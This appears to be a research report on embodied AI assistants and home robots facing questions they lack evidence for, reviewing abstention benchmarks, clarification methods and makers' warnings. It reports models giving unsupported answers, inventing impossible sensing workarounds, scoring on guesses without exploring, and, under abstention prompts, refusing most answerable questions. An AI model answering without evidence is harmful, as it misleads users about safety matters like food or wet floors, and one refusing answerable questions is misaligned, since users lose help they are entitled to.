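Its score of 86.30 per cent on unavailable information may also be a poor guide to the bathroom case, because that category includes questions about who did something or when, which a model can learn to recognize from the wording alone. Wu and colleagues give no separate score for ordinary questions about rooms the robot had not entered.

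### Are the lowest scores a product of the test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on about 1 per cent of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, abstained on 28.61 per cent. The stronger model is unlikely to be so much worse at noticing missing evidence, and the instructions are a likely reason for the gap. The default prompt may have pushed models towards giving a short answer, but Wu and colleagues do not print it, although they do print two prompts that invite abstention.

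In the photograph test by He and Chen, models that rarely declined to answer unanswerable questions could recognize most of them when asked to judge whether they were answerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 1 per cent is therefore weak evidence about what it could detect, but better evidence about how a robot would behave if its maker gave it similar instructions.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and made its instructions public. It used 1,250 images from five robotics datasets to generate 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The default prompt, which did not mention declining, told the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and to respond with what it would do to complete the task.

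Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9 per cent of the instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26.4 per cent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 39.0 per cent. These figures cannot show whether models have improved since AbstainEQA, because the tasks and prompts differ.

One of the eight categories covers requests that need a sensor or ability the robot lacks, such as "Does the orange smell bad?" GPT-5.4 abstained on 8.5 per cent of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.9 per cent. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures with the help of another model and found that GPT-5.4 often invented a way to make the measurement. In 188 cases it proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. In other cases it planned to carry an item to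 an "odor sensor area" or to move closer and listen for buzzing.

In 287 of the cases counted as failures to abstain, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for an object that was not in view and then continuing with the task. These responses are more defensible than the other failures, because a person who asks for a missing note might be glad if the robot looked for it.

Partial evidence is also a problem. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found that models tended to abstain when the image or text they needed was absent, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. A robot that glimpses a strip of bathroom tile through a half-open door has degraded evidence of this kind. No model in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) exceeded 55 per cent on both abstention precision and abstention recall for spatial questions with partly hidden views.

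Some models do not reliably decline to answer when they have no images at all. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question without images. Gemma-4-31B, also without images, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects.

### What happens when the prompt permits abstention

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Wu and colleagues tried a short prompt warning that a question might call for abstention, and a detailed one describing the five types with typical phrases for each. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the recorded walks and a program called HM-EQA for the exploring robot.

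Recall rose sharply, but so did needless refusals. The number of needless refusals follows from the published figures, because half of the questions are answerable:

share of answerable questions declined = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Setting and prompt | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded walk, default | 28.6% | 76.9% | 9% |
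| Recorded walk, short | 75.9% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Recorded walk, detailed | 61.9% | 60.1% | 41% |
| Exploring robot, default | 27.2% | 56.8% | 21% |
| Exploring robot, short | 81.5% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Exploring robot, detailed | 99.5% | 49.9% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, the exploring robot declined 183 of the 184 unanswerable questions and all 184 answerable ones, so its near-perfect recall came from refusing almost every question.

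Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what people ask. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 questions, of which 32.4 per cent are unanswerable, as in the survey. Based on the recorded-walk figures, the short prompt would cut unsupported answers from 231 to 78 but raise needless refusals from 58 to 389, adding 331 refusals to prevent 153 unsupported answers. If every unsupported answer is wrong and every withheld answer would have been right, the prompt is worthwhile when an error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Questions about whether a floor is wet easily meet that condition, unlike questions about the colour of a cushion.

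*Semantic Flip* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model, from a later experiment on 380 of the AbstainEQA questions, half of them answerable. With the detailed prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B abstained on 95 per cent of the unanswerable questions but answered only 24 of the 190 answerable ones. Its F1 score was 0.674, while a program that declined every question would score 0.667.

Yeke and colleagues found that a prompt with an abstention policy and examples raised the abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4 to 88.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The results show that these models readily follow an instruction to decline more often. But all 1,000 instructions in the experiment called for abstention, so it did not test whether the robot would still carry out an ordinary request, such as fetching a clearly visible sponge.

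### Why more reasoning did not help

Many models can write out their reasoning before they reply, which might reveal that an observation is missing. For example, a robot could infer that a question concerns the bathroom, search its images and find none of that room.

Wu and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without such reasoning. In the Qwen3-VL family, recall rose slightly with reasoning for the smallest model, from 23.59 to 25.55 per cent, but fell for the largest, from 31.30 to 21.70 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. The largest Qwen model abstained less often with reasoning, but the share of its abstentions that were correct rose from 87.52 to 91.73 per cent.

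In a more extreme case from *Semantic Flip*, adding "let us think step by step" to the detailed prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recall from 95 to 20 per cent and raised the share of answerable questions it answered from 13 to 93 per cent. The average of these two figures rose only from 54 to 57 per cent, and refusing at random would give 50 per cent. Reasoning made the model far more willing to answer but hardly improved its ability to tell which questions it could answer.

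Reasoning had a less consistent effect on requests that needed a missing sensor or ability. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 25.6 per cent of them without reasoning, 40.9 per cent with a little, and 24.7 per cent with the most. Its abstention rate across all eight categories fell from 14.2 per cent without reasoning to 9.8 per cent with the most. Yeke and colleagues suggest that further reasoning leads a model to come up with plausible plans and workarounds. That would fit GPT-5.4's proposals to squeeze objects with a hand that cannot feel, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

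Using a larger model does not necessarily solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all abstained on between 12.5 and 14.2 per cent of the instructions.

### A word-frequency classifier that matched the trained model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, seemed to work much better. After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answerable and unanswerable questions, its recall rose from 26.9 to 83.3 per cent and its precision from 77.7 to 89.1 per cent. They then repeated the experiment with random images and with no images:

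| Method | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.9% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned, correct images | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuned, no images | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 85.1% | 86.5% |

The classifier in the last row is a simple statistical program that never receives an image. It gives each word w in a question the weight

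weight(w) = (number of times w appears in the question) × log(N / N_w),

where N is the number of training questions and N_w is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones. The program learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points towards abstention, adds up the evidence and declines if the total is high enough.

The word "who" was one of the signs that a question was unanswerable. A robot usually has not recorded the repair of a stair railing, for example, so a program can correctly decline to say who did it without looking at the railing. Differences in style may have provided more clues, because the answerable questions came from OpenEQA and new annotators wrote the unanswerable ones to fit the five types.

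This explains why removing the images made so little difference. If the fine-tuned model had learned to notice when evidence was missing, it should have done much worse with pictures of the wrong home or no pictures at all. But a program that only weighs words did equally well. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model how unanswerable questions are worded.

Such a model fails when the same question is answerable in one home and unanswerable in another. Wu and colleagues asked "What shape is the mirror?" in a scene with one mirror and in a scene with several, and the fine-tuned model gave the same reply both times. It also declined to name a monitor's brand both when the brand was not visible and when an HP logo was in plain view. "Is the bathroom floor wet?" would cause the same problem, because the wording is the same whether or not the robot is in the bathroom.

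Test designers can remove this shortcut by using every question twice, once with images that show the answer and once with images that do not. Any method that reads only the words must give the same verdict both times, so exactly half its decisions will be right. Wu and colleagues plan to build data of this kind. For their photograph test, He and Chen instead trained a classifier on the questions alone and discarded those whose answerability it could predict, which reduced their pool from 30,386 questions to 8,357.

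*Semantic Flip* leaves the vision-language model unchanged and trains a small additional network, called a gate, to decide whether the model should answer. Some training examples keep the video and rewrite the question so that the video no longer answers it. Others keep the question and erase the object it asks about from every frame.

On the 380 AbstainEQA questions, the gate abstained on 82 per cent of the unanswerable ones. It abstained on 89 per cent of those about unavailable information, although none of the rewriting instructions had targeted that type. But it also declined to answer 91 of the 190 answerable questions.

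Detecting unanswerable questions still seems to have depended heavily on their wording. On a separate test about finding places and objects on a campus, a gate trained only with rewritten questions had an F1 score of 0.95, while one trained only with erased objects scored 0.69, close to the score for refusing every question. Many of the test's unanswerable questions, such as one about the temperature of a laboratory, are easy to recognize without the video.

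### The robot that never arrived

AbstainEQA shows that a model can correctly refuse to answer without using its images. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can also answer correctly without making the trip it is asked about.

The experiment consisted of 200 episodes in simulated homes. In each one, the robot had to find an object, such as a sink, and then answer multiple-choice questions about what it should have passed on the way. One question was whether the robot had seen a sink or a houseplant first. The 800 questions had two to four options each, so random guessing would get 33.0 per cent right on average.

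The same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered the questions with different amounts of evidence:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and name of the target room, but no images | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images from its own attempt to find the object | 45.5% |
| Question, options and images from a replay of the correct route | 57.4% |

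The robot did not reach its target in any of the 200 episodes. It travelled 1.03 metres on average, while the correct routes averaged from 6.6 metres within one room to 22.9 metres through four or more rooms. It still answered every question, and its score of 45.5 per cent was almost exactly what the model achieved with no images. Anyone who saw only that score might have thought the robot had explored the home and remembered some of what it saw.

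In one pilot episode, the robot took eight actions without changing its position, then answered both of its questions correctly. One question was "Was a toilet visible in the kitchen?" The robot chose "No", a safe guess for almost any kitchen. It could also have chosen "Cannot determine", but that would have lost it a point. The same incentive to guess arises with photographs.

The robot's images may have affected its answers even though the totals were similar, because differences on two types of question cancelled out. On questions about whether an object had been visible, the robot scored 40.7 per cent, against 57.5 per cent for the model without images. On questions about whether something had later gone out of view, it scored 61.8 per cent, against 36.3 per cent without images. The comparison is imperfect, because the version without images was told the name of the target room and the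 robot was not given it when it answered.

### Flaws that the researchers found in their own questions

Replaying the correct route raised the score by 11.9 percentage points, so the robot had missed useful evidence. Garg and colleagues examined the eight kinds of question separately to find out how much of that gain came from looking at the images.

Four kinds of question, 397 of the 800 in total, were largely answerable from text. Without images, the model answered 65.0 per cent of the questions about identifying a room correctly, helped by the name of the target room and by what homes are usually like. It scored 60.3 per cent on questions about the order in which objects appeared when given only the answer options.

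Another kind of question was whether an object had been visible and then gone out of view. The replay included the first and last images of the object, but no later image without it. In one example, a bed is visible at the start and disappears when the robot turns, so the correct answer is "Yes", but both images show the bed. With the replay, the model scored 39.6 per cent on these questions, far below the robot that never arrived.

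A different flaw made it too easy to answer how many rooms the robot had entered. The number of images supplied with the question equalled the number of rooms in 69 of 116 cases, so a program that only counted the images would have scored 59.5 per cent. The model scored 68.1 per cent with the replay, and some of its correct answers may have come from counting images.

Leaving out the last two kinds of question gives a rough idea of how much these flaws matter. On the remaining 582 questions, the replay scored about 59 per cent and the robot about 45 per cent, so having the right images still helped. But the model without images scored about 50 per cent, so most of the replay's score could still be achieved from the text alone.

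The model tested has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. It chose each move from its current view, without a record of earlier moves. The software also ended an episode if the robot stayed in the same position for eight steps in a row, even if it was turning to look around. This happened in 172 of the 200 episodes. A better robot might well have reached many of the targets, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how such a robot would perform. However, a robot that navigates better could still get credit for answers it had guessed.

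The team also tested MomaGraph-R1, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for household tasks. It never reached a target either, and the software let it answer only if it declared that it had finished. It gave 128 usable answers to the 800 questions, and 54 of those answers were right. That is 42.2 per cent of its answers but 6.8 per cent of all the questions. Customers would need the second figure to know how often the robot was useful, though a company could honestly advertise the first.

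### Testing a robot before it goes on sale

In these experiments, models could correctly refuse a question because of its wording or correctly answer one because of what homes are usually like. A product test therefore has to check what the robot had observed as well as what it said.

A tester could ask the robot exactly the same question about the bathroom floor in three runs in the same home. The robot passes through the bathroom when the floor is dry in one run and when it is wet in another, and never goes in during the third. The correct replies are "dry", "wet" and that it has not seen the floor, though offering to go and look would be better still in the third run. A robot that always says "dry", always declines or judges by the wording alone gets one of the three right.

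The tester should save the images that the robot had when it answered, because a robot that entered the bathroom may not have seen what it was asked about if its camera was pointing at the mirror. Repeating the test with the images removed, or replaced by images from another home, shows how many of the answers depended on them.

Evaluators should count unsupported answers and needless refusals separately, ideally for each type of question. Without the breakdown by type, a robot that gives opinions about paintings could look as dangerous as one that says a floor is dry without having seen it. Evaluators should also test the robot with the instructions it will have in customers' homes, since one short prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall by 47 percentage points but made it refuse most of the questions it could have answered.

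Ordinary use would not quickly reveal that a robot is answering without checking. If a bathroom floor is dry 95 per cent of the time, a robot that never leaves its charger can always say "dry" and be right that often. To detect this, a tester has to wet the floor and then ask the robot about it.

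## Looking again or asking before answering

A robot asked about a bathroom floor it has not seen can go and look, or ask someone who has just been there, instead of guessing or declining to answer. Both take time and may annoy people, so a designer has to decide when the robot knows enough to answer without doing either.

### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method called KnowNo. In the paper's example, a robot stands at a counter with a plastic bowl and a metal one, and someone tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

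In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability, and KnowNo keeps the options above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold. Suppose the designer accepts that the right option may be missing from the set in 20 per cent of tasks. The designer collects nine earlier tasks for which the right option is known, and notes the probability that the model gave to that option each time:

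0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.15

Subtracting each from 1 gives a score that is high when the model had little confidence in the right option:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

With n examples and an accepted miss rate of ε, the designer takes the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up). Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

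If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.42, both remain options and the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities were 0.93 and 0.03, the robot would act without asking.

The method works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the nine earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten scores. The set misses the right option only if the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance.

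This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces a lower threshold and therefore more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the system still chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time. However, it needed help in 86 per cent of tasks, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

### Where the guarantee stops

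In the kitchen test with the better model, the robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of tasks, above the target of 85 per cent, but completed only 76 per cent. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot can still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a bowl. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62 per cent of tasks and completed 51 per cent.

The promised rate is also an average over tasks like those used for calibration. Suppose the set misses the right option in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks and 50 per cent of confusing ones. If a third of the calibration tasks were confusing, the overall miss rate is

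2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.20.

In a cluttered home where two thirds of the tasks are confusing, the same threshold misses 35 per cent. The robot would still report 80 per cent confidence, because the calculation does not detect that the home is different.

Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting calibration examples from its owner. They used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Few owners would spend that long labelling examples, and even fewer would do it again after moving house.

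KnowNo also assumes that the person helps faithfully. That is reasonable for the bowls, since the person decides which one to heat. But the method does not account for human error, or for people telling the robot facts it could not observe. Someone who says when the rice went into the refrigerator may be wrong.

### When to stop looking

In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot has looked around enough to answer a question. Asked whether the kitchen dishwasher is open, the robot starts with every possible answer. It drives around taking pictures, removes answers that fall below a threshold, and stops when only one remains.

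The difficulty is that a model can be confident about a picture that has nothing to do with the question. In the experiments, the model gave confident answers while the robot faced an empty wall. The researchers therefore also had the model estimate how relevant each view was, and gave each answer y the score

relevance × (probability of y − 1).

Suppose the threshold is −0.3. Facing a wall, the model gives "open" a probability of 0.95, but the relevance is only 0.05. The scores for "open" and "closed" are about −0.003 and −0.048, so both answers stay. In front of the dishwasher, the relevance is 0.9 and "open" has a probability of 0.9. Its score is −0.09, while "closed" scores −0.81 and drops out.

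The team calibrated the method on 300 simulated scenarios and tested it on 200 others. It answered correctly 58 per cent of the time using about 71 per cent of the allowed steps, whereas a simple relevance threshold needed 85 per cent. Many of the errors occurred because the model misread the right object when it was already in view, so more looking would not have helped.

If the robot runs out of steps while several answers are still possible, it picks the most likely one based on its most relevant view. That works for a benchmark, but a robot sent to check for a wet floor should report that it did not get a clear view of the floor.

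### Listing the evidence before moving

A robot can waste steps if it doesn't first work out what it needs to see. *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around existing vision-language models. The system starts by listing the observations it needs to answer the question. Each item must be something the robot could observe, and it must not assume an answer. For the bathroom question, "a close view of the whole floor" would qualify, but "a view of the puddle" would not, because it assumes there is a puddle.

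The system turns the list into steps, chooses actions to carry them out, and saves useful pictures and results on an "evidence board". It answers from what is on the board. The researchers tested it on 3,436 questions in simulated rooms, some of which required the robot to move objects, with a limit of 30 actions per question:

| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, no movement | 40.5% | 46.4% |
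| Ordinary exploring agent | 45.6% | 55.7% |
| EviSeek | 52.7% | 59.3% |

Removing the list but keeping the division into steps lowered accuracy with Qwen by 6.1 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from stating what to look for. With both models, EviSeek did worse than the ordinary agent at comparing measurements such as distances. It keeps pictures but builds no map with measured lengths.

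EviSeek's list does not stop it from answering too soon. It can close a step without having saved any evidence for it, and the benchmark counts an abstention as a wrong answer. A home robot could check the same kind of list before it answers. If the item "a close view of the whole floor" is still empty, the robot can say that it has not seen the whole floor up close.

A second test, on navigation, shows why the check matters. A model given only the question scored 53.79 out of 100 for correctness, while an ordinary agent that explored the home scored 40.09. EviSeek scored 63.09, but only 41.60 when the score also included whether its pictures supported the answer. *Beyond the Destination* (2025), which introduced the test, includes a prompt telling an exploring agent to "avoid stating uncertainty".

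### Credit only for supported answers

Both tests took place in simulation, whereas *JRDB-AVR* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses video from a real robot moving through crowded places. A typical question is whether the person near a café counter was carrying a bag before joining a group. The agent has to request views by time and direction because it does not receive the full panorama. It then answers and draws a box around the person the answer is about.

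An answer earns the combined score only if it is correct and the box is on the right person. On 2,098 questions, the results included:

| Agent | Correct answer | Correct evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method by combined score | 32.98% | 11.82% | 5.96% |
| The team's own agent | 38.51% | 27.50% | 14.54% |
| Same agent, unable to choose its views | 26.83% | 8.06% | 3.62% |
| Same agent, without its stored record of the scene | 37.66% | 18.22% | 9.20% |

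The last row shows that removing the stored record of people, actions and positions reduced the share of answers with correct support by more than a third. Accuracy fell by less than one point, so the record might have seemed useless if accuracy had been the only measure.

Even the full agent lacked correct evidence for 62 per cent of its correct answers. Not all of those were guesses, since the agent may have looked at the right person but drawn the box badly. The models were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

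### When the first pictures fall short

Training can improve how an agent searches. In *VIDEOGYM*, Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that starts with a few frames from a long video and can then search descriptions, speech and images, or request more frames from a chosen period. The reward was higher for correct answers backed by useful searches than for correct answers without any search, and it fell as the agent took more turns.

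The researchers compared two versions of the agent. One trained on a fixed mix of question types, while VideoGym kept shifting the other's training towards the types it was getting wrong. They tested both on 160 new questions, including 96 for which the first frames did not contain enough evidence. People checked what each agent had found against the original video, without knowing which agent had found it.

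On those 96 questions, the share with sufficient evidence rose from 59.4 to 71.9 per cent (57 to 69 questions), and the share with both sufficient evidence and a correct answer rose from 49.0 to 59.4 per cent. The sample is small and covers one pair of trained agents. The 95 per cent interval for the first gain runs from 1 to 24 percentage points, and the interval for the second begins at zero.

An agent could also avoid wrong answers by abstaining after a search fails. The better agent lacked sufficient evidence for 27 of the 96 questions but had to answer them anyway. It got 60 questions right, 57 of them with sufficient evidence and 3 without. Declining to answer the 27 would therefore have avoided 24 wrong answers and lost 3 right ones.

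An agent can also mistake a failed search for evidence. In one example, the agent searched for a name that did not occur in the video, found nothing, and treated the empty result as support for a plausible but wrong answer.

### Agents that ask too much

Asking a person is often quicker than searching, but agents can ask too many questions. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to fetch one particular object after a vague request such as "bring the cup". In unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time but asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. A version that learned by imitating examples asked 1.5 times as many as necessary and succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time.

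The training penalized each question beyond a set budget. Larger budgets led to more success and more questions, so the right setting depends partly on how much the owner minds interruptions.

Telling a model to ask for clarification does not teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with text questions about financial tables. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as the year. One standard prompt made the model ask every time. Another let it choose, and it asked for clarification on 32.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41.0 per cent of the clear ones.

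Their training method, CIGAsk, penalizes the model for asking about a clear question or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. It also rewards each question according to how much the reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

If the reply to a clarifying question raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The gain is zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 per cent of the clear ones.

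That is much better, but if most users' questions are clear, most of the model's requests for clarification could still be unnecessary. In the main dataset, 16 per cent of the questions were ambiguous. At that rate, out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61 per cent of its requests would be unnecessary.

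Extra questions can annoy the user and worsen the result. In simulated airline and retail tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that success peaked at a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose. The paper suggests that redundant exchanges disrupt the agent's reasoning.

Agents also need to learn when to stop asking. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trained a questioner on pairs of choices between asking and stopping. Once the questioner had the required evidence, it stopped 29 to 33 percentage points more often than the same model with only a prompt.

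A scoring formula that penalises questions can discourage useful ones. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots assisting people, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80 per cent of the time without asking scores 0.80. If asking one question every four steps raised its accuracy to 95 per cent, its score would fall to 0.95/1.25 = 0.76. This penalty may be sensible when the robot is fetching cups, but not when an error could put someone in hospital.

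A better rule is to weigh what the reply could change. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant compare the value of asking with the value of acting immediately, with a penalty for long messages and a limit of ten questions. With the invented prices used earlier for leftovers, discarding the food cost 5, while asking and then acting on a reliable reply cost 0.15 on average. The question was therefore worth asking if the trouble it caused was priced below 4.85. Asking whether there is milk in the door has no value if the milk is in plain view.

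### Which remedy fits which gap

A question to the user helps only if the user knows the answer or can find it out, and another look helps only if there is still something to see. The remedy has to suit the gap:

| What is missing | What can supply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about another place | Going to look | Driving to the bathroom to see the floor |
| The contents of a closed container | Opening it | Lifting the lid of the egg carton |
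| A present quantity that no sensor measures | Another instrument | Putting a probe thermometer into a burger |
| A past event | A record or a witness | Asking the cook when the rice went into the refrigerator |
| What the speaker means | Asking the speaker | Finding out which white cabinet they mean |

A phone or smart glasses cannot move by themselves, so to look again, the assistant has to ask the user to turn a packet over or step closer. The request should be something the user can do. For example, a blind person can turn a bottle slowly in front of the camera more easily than they can point the camera at the label.

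An assistant can also wait for more evidence before answering. *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026) points out that an immediate answer about live video may be premature because the evidence has not yet appeared. If one temperature reading doesn't show whether an oven is off, the assistant can take another in ten minutes.

None of this recovers what went unrecorded, such as how long the rice has been on the stove. The agents in JRDB-AVR and VideoGym could go back to an earlier moment only because a camera had filmed it.

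### One question about the rice

Suppose someone asks at lunchtime whether last night's rice is safe, and the refrigerator's log shows a steady 4 °C since the evening. A good question would be, "How long did the rice sit out after cooking before it went into the refrigerator?" The device has no record of that time, and its advice depends on the answer.

"Did you store it properly?" would be worse, because the user would have to know the storage rules. "It wasn't out for long, was it?" encourages the user to say no, since that answer lets them eat the rice. "Can you tell me more about the rice?" is too broad, and the user might reply with the recipe.

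| The user's reply | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| "Less than an hour." | "That's within the recommended time, and the refrigerator has stayed cold. If your timing is right, it should be fine today. Heat it until it's steaming all the way through." |
| "About an hour and a half." | "That's within the US limit of two hours, but British advice is to chill rice within one. I'd be stricter if it's for a young child or someone who is frail." |
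| "It was out all night." | "Please throw it away. Reheating may not destroy a toxin that formed overnight." |
| "I don't remember." | "Do you remember whether you put it away before you went to bed, or when you cleared up after dinner?" |
| "I didn't cook it." | "Could you ask the person who put it away? I have no record of that." |

If the user doesn't remember, one follow-up about a related event is reasonable, because people often recall an event more easily than a length of time. The assistant can also check whether the refrigerator recorded when its door opened. If neither helps, it should stop asking, because more questions would only press the user to invent a time. It should then say, "I can't tell how long it was out, so I'd throw it away."

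### How far to trust the reply

The user's report is evidence, and its value depends on how often people would give the same reply if it were untrue. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people who ask about their rice left it out too long. Of those who put it away promptly, 95 per cent say so. Of those who left it out too long, 20 per cent also say that they put it away promptly, because they misremember or want their lunch. After that reply, the probability that the rice was out too long is

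0.20 × 0.20 / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

These figures are invented. If only 5 per cent of the people who left the rice out made that mistake, the probability would fall to 1.3 per cent. With the earlier prices, eating the rice made sense if the risk of illness was below 2.5 per cent. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the rice had stood out too long, the risk would be below that limit only if fewer than half of the portions left out too long made someone ill.

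A user's answer deserves more trust when it goes against what they want. Someone hoping to eat the rice has little reason to claim falsely that it sat out all night. The assistant can accept that answer without further questions, because a mistake would only waste a bowl of rice.

The assistant should check a reassuring reply against any records it has. If the user says the rice went into the fridge at eight, but the fridge door stayed shut from seven until midnight, the assistant should mention the conflict and ask again. It also helps to know whether the user saw the event. "I put it away at eight" is better evidence than "Sam usually puts it away", which only describes what usually happens in that household.

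When the assistant stores a reply, it should also record who supplied the fact. A note that "the user said at 12:10 that the rice went in at about 20:00" lets the assistant tell the next person where the time came from. If it stores only "refrigerated at 20:00", it may later present someone's recollection as a sensor reading.

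## Warnings, user reliance and liability

Even an assistant that asks the user a good question will sometimes give a wrong answer. Makers usually prepare for this with a warning in a footnote, on a set-up screen or in the terms of use. A warning helps only if it changes what people do, and after an injury a court may give it less weight than the maker hoped.

### What makers disclose and what they invite people to ask

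Samsung sells refrigerators with a camera feature called AI Vision, which recognizes food and keeps a list of it. Samsung's *Your companion to AI living* advertises the feature under the heading "Always know what's fresh". In a note to an announcement for the CES 2026 trade show, Samsung stated that, as of April 2025, the feature could recognize 37 foods "like fresh fruits and vegetables" but could not identify anything in the door bins or the freezer. Other versions of the note give no number, exclude only the freezer, and add that users may need to check and correct the list.

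These disclosures are useful, but they concern which foods the camera can recognize. A user who read them would learn that the refrigerator may overlook the frozen peas, but not that the camera can't detect whether the rice was left out overnight. Even a camera that recognized every food in every compartment would lack that information, which is needed to judge "what's fresh."

Google places its accuracy warning beside the wrong questions. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) suggests asking "did someone take the dog out today?" and "did something eat my plants in the backyard?" A footnote on the same page warns that Gemini may produce "factually inaccurate or fabricated information" and tells readers to verify it independently. But that footnote is attached to two headings about general knowledge, which cover questions such as which land mammal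 swims fastest. The footnotes to the camera questions cover the subscription and type of camera required. Google also makes owners accept disclosures before they can turn on the camera features, but an owner may do that months before asking a camera question.

Meta's *AI glasses for foodies* (2024) invites people to "cook with confidence and stay safe". It suggests asking the glasses for substitute ingredients and for changes to cooking times. A wrong substitute could be dangerous for someone with an allergy, and a wrong cooking time could leave chicken unsafe to eat. The page's only footnote is about where a photo-editing feature is available. Meta may well warn about errors in its terms of use, but few people will think of those while cooking.

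### Does stated uncertainty change what people do?

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues published *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. Some replies opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", and others with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but...". The first-person hedge made people less likely to agree with the AI and made their answers more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

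The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 92 per cent of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's", 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4 per cent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" may be due to chance, but the drop to 4 per cent is far too large for that.

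Such a drop in reliance is not always good. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" before answers that are right 80 per cent of the time, and people ignore nearly all of them, they lose four right answers for every wrong one they avoid. The same phrase can also have different effects in different contexts. *Rel-A.I* (2024) reports that reliance on an expression such as "I'm pretty sure" could vary by up to 20 per cent, depending on factors such as people's earlier experience with the system and how human it sounded.

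In the 2025 paper *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

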